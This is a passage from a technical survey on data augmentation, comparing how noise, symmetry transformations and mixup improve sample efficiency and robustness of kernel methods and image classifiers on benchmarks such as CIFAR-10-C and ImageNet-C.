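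Suppose the only inputs are the four rotations of one shoe, and the kernel is 1 for identical pictures and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two kernels is 3/4 for identical pictures and −1/4 for other pairs, so D is 3/16. With label noise of variance 1, a negligible penalty and plenty of data, the guaranteed gain is about 0.19/n. The actual gain is 3/n, because the ordinary fit estimates four separate averages with an error of 4/n, and averaging them reduces the error to 1/n. Elesedy's limit proves that the gain is never zero, but here the limit is 16 times smaller than the actual gain.

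### Finite and continuous groups in kernel regression

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, found how fast the error can fall when the target function is invariant. Their inputs are uniformly distributed over a compact manifold, a smooth closed surface of any dimension. The target has s derivatives whose squares have a finite average. Up to constant factors, the error of kernel ridge regression with an invariant kernel is

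(label noise variance × volume / n)^(2s/(2s + d)).

The volume and the dimension d are those of the quotient space, in which each orbit is a single point. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no other method can improve on this worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

Invariance to a finite group leaves the effective dimension of the input space unchanged and divides its effective volume by |G|, the number of transformations in the group, so n examples are worth as much as n|G| without the invariance. Invariance to a continuous group, such as all rotations, usually lowers the effective dimension, which makes the error fall faster as n grows.

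For example, a function on the surface of a globe has d = 2 without symmetry, so with s = 2 the error falls as n^(−0.67). If quarter turns about the axis don't change the function, each example counts as four, and the error is 2.5 times lower at every n. If no turn about the axis changes the function, it depends only on latitude, so d is 1 and the error falls as n^(−0.8). Ignoring constants, n examples are then worth n^1.2 examples without the symmetry. That is 4 times as many for a thousand examples and 16 times as many for a million, so the relative value of a continuous symmetry increases with the amount of data.

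Tahmasebi and Jegelka list the gains for several kinds of data:

| Data | Symmetry | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of m items | Reordering | m! times the examples |
| Images of m by m pixels | Shifts that wrap around the edges | m² times the examples |
| m eigenvectors of a matrix | Flipping the sign of each | 2^m times the examples |
| Clouds of m points in space | Reordering, rotation and shifts | m! times the examples, and 3m − 6 dimensions instead of 3m |

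The last row is only a heuristic, because their point clouds lie in a box whose opposite faces are joined, and most rotations don't map such a box to itself.

With these gains, a 28-by-28 image would count as 784 images, but the theorem requires s to be greater than d/2. If the 784 pixels are independent, the target would need more than 392 derivatives.

Small data sets also gain less than the full factor of |G|. The proof depends on how many waves on the surface are invariant. On a circle with one reflection, 2 of the 3 waves with frequency at most 1 are invariant, and 11 of the 21 with frequency at most 10. The share approaches one half only at high frequencies, which a learner can fit only with many examples. Bietti and colleagues reach the same conclusion for finite groups acting on a sphere, where the effective gain rises toward |G| as n grows.

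For functions of 20 numbers whose order does not matter, the gain from symmetry augmentation is far below its limit of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ at any realistic data size. An estimate of the gain is the number of independent polynomials up to some degree, divided by the number that do not depend on the order. This ratio is 10.5 for degree 1, 58 for degree 2 and 886 for degree 4.

Bietti and colleagues also describe a result for high-dimensional inputs. If the invariant share of the polynomials falls in proportion to d^(−α) as the input dimension d grows, the number of examples needed to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ falls from about d^ℓ to about d^(ℓ−α). With d = 784 and α = 1, a quadratic would need about 800 examples instead of 615,000, up to constants. This gain applies to low-degree functions, so it does not require enough data to fit very fine detail.

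### Noise in kernel regression

*Random Smoothing Regularization in Kernel Gradient Descent Learning* gives the corresponding rates for noise. With Gaussian noise, its method has a squared error of order

n^(−2s/(2s + d)),

up to a power of log n. This is the same exponent that Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula gives without any symmetry. It is also the best possible exponent when the data fill the whole input space. Noise therefore doesn't beat the limit for ordinary smooth functions, whereas symmetry changes the limit itself.

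Noise helps when the kernel's smoothness does not match the target's. Ridge regression can reach the best rate if the kernel is at least half as smooth as the target, but less was known about rougher kernels. Averaging over noise makes the kernel smoother, and the paper proves that the best rate is then achievable however rough the original kernel was, as long as its functions are continuous. This may matter for neural networks, since very wide networks of rectified linear units behave like a kernel method with a rough kernel.

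Here d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of inputs. If the data lie along a curve in the plane and s = 2, the error falls as n^(−0.8) instead of n^(−0.67). Rotational symmetry on the globe gives the same improvement, but there the inputs vary in two directions and the target depends on only one of them, whereas on the curve the inputs themselves vary in only one direction. The method can be used without knowing the curve, but the noise level has to depend on d. The paper sets σ in proportion to n^(−1/(2s + d)), so in this example σ shrinks by a factor of 2.5 each time n grows a hundredfold.

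Laplace-type noise gives the same exponent with a slightly different power of log n. For targets with a tensor structure, which are roughly those smooth in each input separately, the exponent becomes 2s/(2s + 1) for any number of inputs, so extra inputs add only logarithmic factors.

Noise augmentation alone does not guarantee these rates. The model has one weight per training example, so gradient descent would eventually reproduce every label, including the label noise. It fits broad patterns first and fine detail later, so stopping early keeps most of the pattern and leaves out most of the label noise. The number of steps should grow as n^((2s₀ + 2s)/(2s + d)), where s₀ is the smoothness of the original kernel. For s = s₀ = 2 and d = 1, the exponent is 1.6, so ten times as much data needs about 40 times as many steps.

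Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, removes the need to stop training at the right moment, because any number of steps above a minimum works. The paper describes this minimum as a polynomial in log n, but the minimum required by its theorems grows as a power of n.

The training loss in the paper also differs from the augmented loss. It compares each label with the average prediction over the noisy copies, so it leaves out the variance of the predictions across copies, which is the source of Bishop's gradient penalty. The paper argues that the two losses approach each other as the noise level shrinks. The results therefore apply to a model that averages over noise in both training and use, and less directly to an ordinary network trained on noisy copies at a fixed σ.

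### Exchange rates for image classifiers

No formula gives the number of training examples an augmentation is worth for a neural network, but one can measure it directly. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) used CINIC-10, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but larger, with about 200,000 images. They trained residual networks without augmentation on between 1,000 and 192,000 images. They then trained the same network with augmentation on 48,000 images, and used the first set of results to estimate how many images would have given the same accuracy without augmentation.

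| Augmentation | Value of each image, in ordinary images |
|---|---|
| Left-right flips | 1.88 |
| Upside-down flips | 1.25 |
| Random crops | 2.59 |
| Left-right flips and crops | 3.79 |
| Random changes of perspective | 2.50 |
| Random changes of colour | 0.93 |
| Blur | 0.76 |

Training on 48,000 images with left-right flips worked about as well as training on 90,000 without them, a factor of about 1.9. This is close to the kernel theory's limit of 2, the number of elements in the flip group. The factor was 1.91 and 1.89 for two other convolutional networks and 1.41 for ConvMixer, a more general design.

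The theory's prediction is much less accurate for crops. Cropping pads the image by four pixels on every side and cuts out a window of the original size, which allows 81 positions, but the measured factor is 2.59. Cropping can remove part of the picture, so it is not an exact symmetry, and convolutional networks are already approximately equivariant to shifts. The combined gain from flips and crops also differs slightly from the product of their separate gains, which is 1.88 times 2.59, or 4.87.

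A few augmented copies of each image give most of the gain. Two fixed random crops of an image were worth 1.90 training examples, four were worth 2.36, and a fresh crop at every step was worth 2.59. This fits the theory for simpler learners, in which partial augmentation reaches the same rate as augmentation with the full group.

Augmentations that do not match the data's symmetry help less, and can reduce the value of each training example. Upside-down flips have the same group size as left-right flips but gained only 25% on photographs, which usually have a right way up. On handwritten digits (MNIST), left-right flips reduced the value of each image to 0.40 and upside-down flips to 0.23. On handwritten letters (EMNIST), where the mirror image of a "b" is a "d", the values were 0.16 and 0.17, so 48,000 letters with flips were worth about 8,000 without. Values above 1 on MNIST are hard to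 interpret because accuracy is so close to its ceiling that tiny differences correspond to huge numbers of images.

Geiping and colleagues also fitted curves of accuracy against the number of training images to see how the gains change with more data. A heavy policy called TrivialAug applies one random alteration from a list of 14, along with flips and crops. With 50,000 real images, it was worth about 100,000 extra ones, but its value dropped quickly as the real data grew. Left-right flips gained less at first but kept some value up to 350,000 images, a figure extrapolated from training sets of at most 192,000. If it is right, even the flips' gain eventually fades, unlike the gain from a correct symmetry in the linear model. Perhaps mirrored photographs are not quite as natural as the originals, or large networks learn the symmetry from the data.

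One study compared random flips with three ways of building the same invariance into the network. Networks trained on flipped images did better with small and medium training sets, and the invariant networks caught up as the data grew. Augmentation must therefore do something besides teaching the invariance, at least when data are scarce. Another experiment supports this. A network had to recognise rotated copies of ten CIFAR-10 images, one from each class, and training with flips and crops helped, although rotation alone never produces a flipped or cropped picture.

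Geiping and colleagues attribute the additional benefit to randomness in training. A new alteration at each step keeps the gradients noisy, and noisy training tends to end in flat minima, where moving the weights a little barely changes the loss. On CIFAR-10, flips and crops raised the spread of the gradients at the end of training from 13.2 to 24.7, and their measure of flatness from 11.4 to 16.3. When they put four fixed copies of each image in the same batch, both numbers fell below those for no augmentation. But with a different network on CIFAR-100, flips and crops left both numbers almost unchanged (46.4 and 7.8). Flatness may therefore explain only some of the gain.

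The exchange rate also depends on the test images. When the same networks were tested on CIFAR-10 instead of CINIC-10, blur was worth 1.40 and upside-down flips 0.68. The two collections contain similar pictures that were processed differently. The gains also rose with network width. Geiping and colleagues did not measure additive noise, so their table does not show whether noise is worth a roughly fixed number of images in a network, as it is in the linear model.

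### A bound based on how far the copies move

Bouyahia and colleagues approach the question through information theory. They bound the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the augmented training set. For n examples and k random transformations, the bound is a constant R, which measures how widely the loss varies, times the sum of three terms:

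- √(2 × KL divergence between the original data distribution and the augmented one). This term is zero if the data have the symmetry.
- √(2/n × the information that the trained model retains about its training examples), when training uses the loss averaged over each orbit. If the data are invariant, this averaging never increases the information.
- √(2/k × the information that the trained model retains about the particular transformations), averaged over examples. This term is zero under full augmentation.

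The group diameter links these terms to distance. It is the average distance that a random transformation moves an input, for the input where that average is largest. Gaussian noise therefore has a diameter too, about 28σ for 784 pixels. If a quarter, half and three-quarter turn each move the shoe by 10, and no other picture moves farther on average, the four rotations, including the one that leaves the picture unchanged, have a diameter of 7.5, the same as noise with σ = 0.27.

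Bouyahia and colleagues show that a small diameter bounds the first and third terms, under smoothness conditions on the data and the learning algorithm. The bound on the first term is the diameter times how quickly the data density changes along an orbit, so it is zero at any diameter if the data have the symmetry.

They expect moderate augmentation to be best, but their worked example with Gaussian noise does not show this. The task is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian by averaging the examples and the added noise. With one dimension, a data variance of 1, 100 examples and 10 noise draws, the three terms are:

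| Noise variance | Change in the data | Dependence on examples | Dependence on noise draws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The figures here include a factor on the noise that is missing from the printed formula for the second term. Noise reduces the dependence on individual examples, but the other two terms grow faster than it shrinks, so the bound is lowest with no noise. This is correct for this task, because adding random numbers to the data can only make an estimate of the mean worse.

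The bound can also be very loose. If the group is finite, the third term is at most √(2 log|G|/k). For the orderings of 20 items and a loss between 0 and 1, this lets the term add up to 0.60 to the gap when 58 random orderings are used. In the theory of Tahmasebi and colleagues, 58 orderings are enough to match the error of full augmentation up to a constant factor, for quadratic functions. A smaller gap does not guarantee a smaller error either, since a model that ignores its inputs has almost no gap. The bound therefore can't be converted into a number of examples, unlike the linear formulas and the measured exchange rates.

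## Which corruptions each protects against

Geiping and colleagues found that the same augmentation can help more on one set of test images than on another with similar content, and that the differences are larger when the test images are corrupted. The smoothing account predicts that noise training protects against many kinds of fine-grained corruption, since a smoother function reacts less to any small change in the pixels. The symmetry account predicts that training on rotated copies protects against rotation and little else, since an image's orbit under rotation contains no speckled or foggy versions of it.

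### The corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of damage to the ImageNet validation images:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (caused by the randomness of light) and impulse noise (the kind that bit errors cause).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
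- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness.
- Digital: changes of contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption comes at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C applies similar corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions but allow training on anything else.

To score a network on one type of damage, they add up its error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better. For images with Gaussian noise, for example, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports an error of 88.6% for AlexNet and 70.7% for ResNet-50, a newer network. ResNet-50 therefore scores 80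 on this type. Its mCE over all 15 types is 76.7.

A relative version of the score first subtracts each network's error on clean images, which is 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50. Gaussian noise adds 45.1 points to AlexNet's error and 46.8 to ResNet-50's, so ResNet-50's relative score is 104. ResNet-50 is more accurate on noisy images only because it starts from a lower error. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that relative robustness across the whole benchmark had hardly changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

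ImageNet-C contains no rotations or shifts, so it can't test the main benefit that the symmetry account predicts. Its companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, includes them as short sequences in which a picture slowly slides, turns or tilts, and measures how often a network's predicted class changes from one frame to the next.

### Noise training on the benchmarks, 2019 and 2020

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained networks on noisy copies of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew a new noise level for each image, between zero and a fixed maximum, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. On CIFAR-10-C, a maximum of 0.1 raised the average accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2%. Accuracy under shot noise rose from 59% to 92%, but it fell from 86% to 19% under the most severe contrast change and from 77% to 38% in the thickest fog.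 A maximum of 0.4 reduced the average to 74.7% on these small images, but raised it from 45.0% to 52.6% on the larger ImageNet images.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used nearly the same training method in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Rusak and colleagues changed it by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, leaving half of each batch clean, and using a single noise level of 0.5 for the other half. The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary network, then that of the noise-trained one.

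| Test images | Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues, ImageNet | Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 → 93.7 | 76.2 → 74.3 | 76.1 → 75.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 → 92.3 | 42.9 → 68.2 | 27 → 59 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 → 80.5 | 41.9 → 52.2 | 27 → 38 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 → 89.8 | 58.3 → 61.7 | 45 → 55 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 → 90.8 | 66.3 → 70.0 | 53 → 62 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 → 83.7 | 50.2 → 52.9 | 39 → 47 |
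| Elastic distortion | 86.0 → 84.3 | 56.4 → 60.0 | 45 → 50 |
| Brightness | 94.9 → 92.4 | 69.8 → 66.9 | 68 → 68 |
| Fog | 90.0 → 71.9 | 57.2 → 47.4 | 46 → 44 |
| Contrast | 82.3 → 57.0 | 44.5 → 35.8 | 39 → 39 |
| Average over all types | 77.3 → 82.9 | 50.9 → 57.4 | 39.2 → 49.4 |

Noise training helped against noise, but also against glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which look quite different from noise. In Rusak and colleagues' study, average accuracy on the 12 corruption types other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. This supports the first prediction. No network improved on brightness, fog or contrast, and Yin and colleagues' networks did much worse on fog and contrast.

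An average can hide such losses, depending on the score. Yin and colleagues compute the mCE relative to their own ordinary network instead of AlexNet. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered the mCE only from 100 to 98. The mCE averages ratios of error rates, and the ordinary network's error in fog was so low (10%) that the noise-trained network's 28% is almost three times as high. The losses on fog and contrast therefore cancel most of the gains on other corruptions.

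### The cost in clean accuracy

Ford and colleagues found that accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell as the maximum noise level rose. It was 75.9% without noise and 75.5%, 75.2%, 74.2%, 73.3% and 72.4% at maximum levels of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Rusak and colleagues lost only 0.2 points with a noise level of 0.5, presumably because half of their images stayed clean and the network had already learned from clean ones. A network they trained from scratch with noise did worse than the fine-tuned one.

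They also found that accuracy on ImageNet-C peaked at a noise level of about 0.5. Drawing each image's noise level from five weaker ones, between 0.08 and 0.38, gave almost the same overall accuracy (49.2%) but lower accuracy on corruptions other than noise (45.2% against 47.1%).

Part of the difference between the studies comes from the test images. Rusak and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C images, which are saved as JPEG files, whereas Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions directly. Ford and colleagues tried both. Their noise-trained network recognised 57% of images with the strongest Gaussian noise when they applied the noise directly, but 10% of the published versions, although people can hardly see the difference. In the thickest fog, noise training cut accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6% on the directly corrupted images, and from 42.9% to 40.3% on the published ones. Compression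 may therefore partly explain the milder fog and contrast results of Rusak and colleagues, along with their better training recipe.

### Why fog and contrast get worse

Yin and colleagues explain the losses by the spatial frequencies in an image. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves carry broad shapes and shading, and high-frequency waves carry edges and texture. (This is different from the frequency of a learned function.) Most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies, while Gaussian pixel noise is equally strong at every frequency, so the noise hides fine detail and leaves broad shapes almost untouched.

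A linear model with two features shows how this can make a network more fragile. A coarse feature, 2(s + n₁), and a fine one, 0.5(s + n₂), measure the same quantity s with equal reliability, but the coarse one is four times as large. Here s has variance 1, and n₁ and n₂ are independent errors with variance 0.25. The best weights for predicting s are 0.22 for the coarse feature and 0.89 for the fine one, so each supplies half of the prediction. Training with noise of variance σ² = 0.25 changes both weights to 0.32, so the coarse feature supplies 80% of the prediction.

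The sum of the squared weights falls from 0.84 to 0.20, so the function has become smoother in Bishop's sense, but its slope along the coarse feature has risen by 44%. The output is now much less sensitive to damage to the fine feature and more sensitive to damage to the coarse one. A gradient penalty limits only the total squared slope, so a model can reduce that total while becoming steeper in one direction.

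Yin and colleagues found this pattern in networks by adding a single wave to each test image, always with the same total energy, and measuring the error at each frequency. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network did far better on high frequencies and somewhat worse on the lowest. When they added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

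ImageNet networks trained behind a fixed filter also gained accuracy on some corruptions and lost it on others. A filter that passed only low frequencies raised accuracy under glass blur from 41.9% to 60.0% and lowered it in fog from 57.2% to 40.3%. A filter that removed the lowest frequencies had the reverse effect, raising accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% under contrast changes, and lowering it from 44.9% to 39.8% under Gaussian noise. Clean accuracy with this second filter was 75.0%, about a point below the ordinary network's. These networks saw no noise in training, so the frequencies that a network relies on can produce the trade-off without any smoothing.

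Yin and colleagues found a limit to this explanation when they tried to use it to protect a network against fog. They trained the network with "fog noise", random noise with the same energy at each frequency as the benchmark's fog. The network became more robust to added slow waves but much worse on the benchmark's fog images. Its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the thinnest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fast waves, which carry little of a natural image's energy, but needs the slow ones.

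### Training on transformations

Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues trained all their ordinary networks with random flips and crops. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still dropped from 96.3% on clean images to 54.3% under impulse noise. This fits the prediction that training with a transformation protects only against that transformation. Neither study includes a network trained without flips and crops, though, so these augmentations may have helped a little.

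A broader set of transformations gave a different result. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations, from geometric ones to changes of colour, that a search procedure had chosen for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations, because the benchmark contains those, and trained on the rest. On CIFAR-10-C:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Noise training | AutoAugment |
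|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 85.6% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 70.7% |
| Average over all types | 77.3% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

AutoAugment protected against impulse noise better than noise training did, even though its training images contained no noise, and it helped with every type of damage except pixelation. The strict prediction is wrong for this kind of training. The symmetry account also doesn't describe AutoAugment well, because its changes to colour depth and sharpness destroy information and so have no inverse.

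In a comparison by Rusak and colleagues, AugMix, which blends several altered versions of one picture, did about as well on ImageNet-C as their noise training (48.3% accuracy against 49.4%). It did better on corruptions other than noise (50.4% against 47.1%) and raised clean accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5%. Rusak and colleagues caution that AugMix's alterations may still overlap with the test corruptions. For example, AugMix uses posterising, which reduces the number of colours and looks much like JPEG compression.

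### Studies from 2026

Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained a small residual network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They added Gaussian noise of strength 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 to between 0% and 100% of the images and repeated each setting ten times. With noise of 0.1, accuracy on clean images stayed relatively stable whatever the share of noisy training images, but with noise of 0.3 and 0.5 it declined as that share grew.

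A network trained on clean images recognised only about 25% of pictures in which a fifth of the pixels had been randomly turned black or white. Adding the same noise to 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images never fell below about 91%, even when every training image was noisy. Training on a few strongly blurred images raised accuracy on blurred ones from about 20% to over 80%, but accuracy on clean images dropped by around 20% when a large share of the training images were blurred.

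In practice, a small share of damaged images is enough, which agrees with the good results Rusak and colleagues got by leaving half of each batch clean. The study tested each network only on clean images and on the kind of damage it had trained with, so it cannot show whether the protection carries over to other kinds.

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* does test this. It adds noise inside a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST. For each type of damage, the method compares the network's internal activations on clean and damaged images and computes the covariance of the differences. It then adds Gaussian noise with this covariance to the activations and retrains the later layers on clean images. The noise is strongest in the directions in which the damage moves the activations. The network's accuracy on damaged test images was:

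| Damage | No noise | Equal noise in all directions | Noise shaped by the same damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Impulse noise | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Motion blur | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Rotation | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Black square over the image | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Brightness | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Contrast | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

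Equal noise in all directions helped only against noise, and barely against Gaussian noise. It did nothing for rotation and may have made the model less robust to changes in brightness and contrast. Noise shaped for particular corruptions helped against nearly all of them.

Protection against one type of damage rarely carried over to another. The exceptions were Gaussian and impulse noise, which protected against each other, and noise shaped by snow, which helped with changes in brightness. The method also needs damaged images in advance, so it does not protect against unforeseen corruptions. The paper did not test input noise against these types of damage, but predicts that it would have little or no benefit. The 2019 and 2020 results contradict that prediction for glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression in larger networks.

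These networks are tiny by current standards. The paper includes the same experiment on a pretrained vision transformer, but that model was also small (ViT-tiny), and the test covered only adversarial attacks. Rusak and colleagues cite earlier work in which more training data or a stronger network significantly improved accuracy on corrupted images, so large pretrained models may gain less from noise training.

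### Resemblance as a rival explanation

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that an augmentation helps when its output looks like the test corruption. They built a feature space for image transforms and used it to measure the distance between each augmentation and each corruption, which they call the Minimal Sample Distance. Shorter distances correlated strongly with better performance. Recent augmentation methods protected significantly less well against new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. On this view, much of the progress on ImageNet-C came from augmentations that happen to resemble its 15 corruption types.

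Other results fit this explanation. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all the corruptions but one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise, from 57% to 85% on glass blur and from 73% to 94% on Gaussian blur, all of which closely resemble some of the training corruptions. It hardly changed on fog (90.0% to 90.6%) and fell slightly on brightness (94.9% to 94.1%). Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not protect against other kinds.

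Rusak and colleagues provide a smaller example. They trained a second network to generate the pixel noise that most confuses the classifier, and trained the classifier against it. When the generated noise was independent from pixel to pixel, accuracy on snow was 36%. When neighbouring pixels could vary together, the noise looked more like snowflakes, and accuracy rose to 39% on snow but fell from 47% to 44% on defocus blur.

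The gains from plain noise on pixelation and JPEG compression are harder to explain by resemblance, because neither corruption looks like random speckle to a person. Smoothing and spatial frequency both explain these gains, since the damage is mostly in the fine detail. AutoAugment's gain on impulse noise is also a problem for a simple version of the resemblance account. The account could still hold if the relevant similarity is in the feature space, which need not match a person's impression.

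The losses on fog and contrast separate the accounts most clearly. If an augmentation only helped against what it resembles, noise training would leave accuracy in fog unchanged, but accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The frequency explanation predicts this loss, and the linear example shows that the loss is compatible with smoothing. The fog-noise experiment counts against using spectra alone to measure resemblance, because noise with the same spectrum as fog made fog harder. Most plausibly, resemblance determines how much protection a network gains from an augmentation, while the shift away from fine detail explains what it loses.

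### Random erasing and mixup

None of these studies tested random erasing or mixup on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues describe cutout as improving clean accuracy and not designed for robustness to corruption. In the linear theory of Lin and colleagues, blanking a block of correlated pixels shrinks the weights on strong and weak directions about equally, whereas noise shrinks the weak ones more. This suggests that erasing should not push a network from fine detail towards broad shapes, so it should neither help on speckle nor hurt in fog as noise training does.

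The closest test of erased regions is in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, where a black square covering 36% of the image reduced the network's accuracy to 46%. Noise shaped by such squares raised accuracy to 78% but gave little protection against other damage. This suggests that training on erased images would mainly help a network recognise partly hidden objects.

Patch Gaussian combines cutout and noise by adding Gaussian noise inside a random patch of the image. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison, it reached 43.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary network and 49.4% for full-image noise. It kept clean accuracy at 76.0% and, unlike full-image noise, raised accuracy in fog, from 46% to 54%. Leaving most of the image clean may let the network keep using fine detail.

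The evidence for mixup concerns adversarial attacks instead. Zhang, Deng and colleagues report that training with mixup made a network for reading house numbers much more accurate than ordinary training did under the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes one step in the direction that most increases the loss. They also prove that, for logistic regression, the approximate mixup loss is at least as high as the approximate loss under a small attack, so lowering the first limits the second.

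Their formulas imply that, for a correctly classified picture, centred data and uniform λ, the size of the attack is at most a third of the picture's distance from the classifier's boundary. An attack that small cannot change the class that a linear model assigns, so the theorem limits the loss of confidence and not the number of mistakes. They say that mixup alone may protect only against small, single-step attacks, and leave open whether combining it with adversarial training (training on worst-case perturbed copies of the images) would stop stronger ones.

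### Rotations against worst-case perturbations

Robustness to noise and robustness to small worst-case changes usually go together. Ford and colleagues show why with a linear classifier. If it misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its boundary must lie 0.23 from the clean image, by the same formula that gives the certified radius in randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 numbers, the noisy copies lie about 5.5 from the clean image. For most of the neural networks they tested, the distance to the nearest error was close to what the error rate in noise implied.

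Noise training changes both quantities. In Rusak and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy under an attack of length 0.12 from 41.1% to 49.0%, with no loss on clean images. Adversarial training reached 58.1%, but its clean accuracy was 60.5% instead of 75.2%. It also did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the common corruptions in ImageNet-C, with accuracy of 29.1% against 39.2% overall and 5.8% against 45.8% in fog.

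Robustness to rotations and shifts may conflict with robustness to small changes of every pixel. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) prove a trade-off between the two in a simple statistical setting. They also report it in neural networks, where training with larger rotations and shifts steadily reduced robustness to worst-case pixel changes, and adversarial training with larger pixel changes reduced robustness to rotations and shifts.

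*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves a similar result for an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones. For illustration, suppose that 10,000 pixels each have a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and that one special pixel has a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

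- A classifier that adds up the weak pixels is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.06 reverses all the averages and brings this down to 0.1%.
- A classifier that reads only the special pixel is right 97.7% of the time, and still 97.0% after the same attack.
- A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the special pixel to any of 49 places. The classifier that reads its old position is then right only about 51% of the time.

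The classifier can't find the special pixel, because its value is no larger than the random variation in the weak ones. It has to ignore the 49 places where that pixel could be and rely on the weak pixels, so small changes to them can fool it. Tramèr and Boneh call the two kinds of robustness nearly mutually exclusive in this task.

Singla (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, uses an even simpler task, distinguishing a white dot on a grey image from a black one. The image has 784 pixels, with grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1. A linear classifier that relies on the dot's pixel fails only if an attacker changes that pixel by 1. A shift-invariant linear classifier must weight all pixels equally, so it uses only their sum. An attacker can bring the sum to zero by changing each pixel by 1/784, a perturbation of length 1/28, or about 0.04. Full augmentation with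 shifts gives a linear model the same equal weights, so it carries the same risk here as built-in invariance. The paper also reports that shift invariance lowered adversarial robustness on real data sets with realistic networks.

On real images, adversarial training can have little effect on accuracy under shifts and rotations. Rusak and colleagues tested three adversarially robust networks on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits. On shifted digits, the networks scored 53%, 40% and 55%, compared with 57%, 45% and 61% for ordinary networks of the same design. On rotated digits, two matched their ordinary counterparts at 92% and 89%, and the third scored 93% compared with 94%. The shifts and rotations were random, and a worst-case rotation would be harder to classify.

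In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that augmenting with random rotations and shifts made networks only slightly more robust to the worst rotation and shift of each image. Training on the worst cases and combining predictions over several transformed copies of each image helped much more.

Two lines of work suggest that the conflict is not absolute. Kamath and colleagues propose a training schedule that starts with mild perturbations of both kinds and gradually strengthens them, and they report that it improves both kinds of robustness at once. Randomized smoothing of an exactly rotation-invariant model keeps the exact invariance and adds a guarantee against small perturbations. In the two artificial tasks, enforcing the symmetry removes the feature that resists small changes. Whether this happens in photographs depends on which features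 identify the objects.

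## When each does harm

Noise, rotation and mixup can all lower accuracy by placing a copy of an example where a different label is correct. The model's prediction there becomes a compromise between the two labels. Each augmentation does this in a different way, so each has its own warning signs.

### Noise that erases a class

Suppose there are three training points on a line, with label 0 at −1 and 1 and label 1 at 0. The best function under noise training is the Gaussian-weighted average of the labels, which at the middle point equals

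f(0) = 1 / (1 + 2 exp(−1/(2σ²))).

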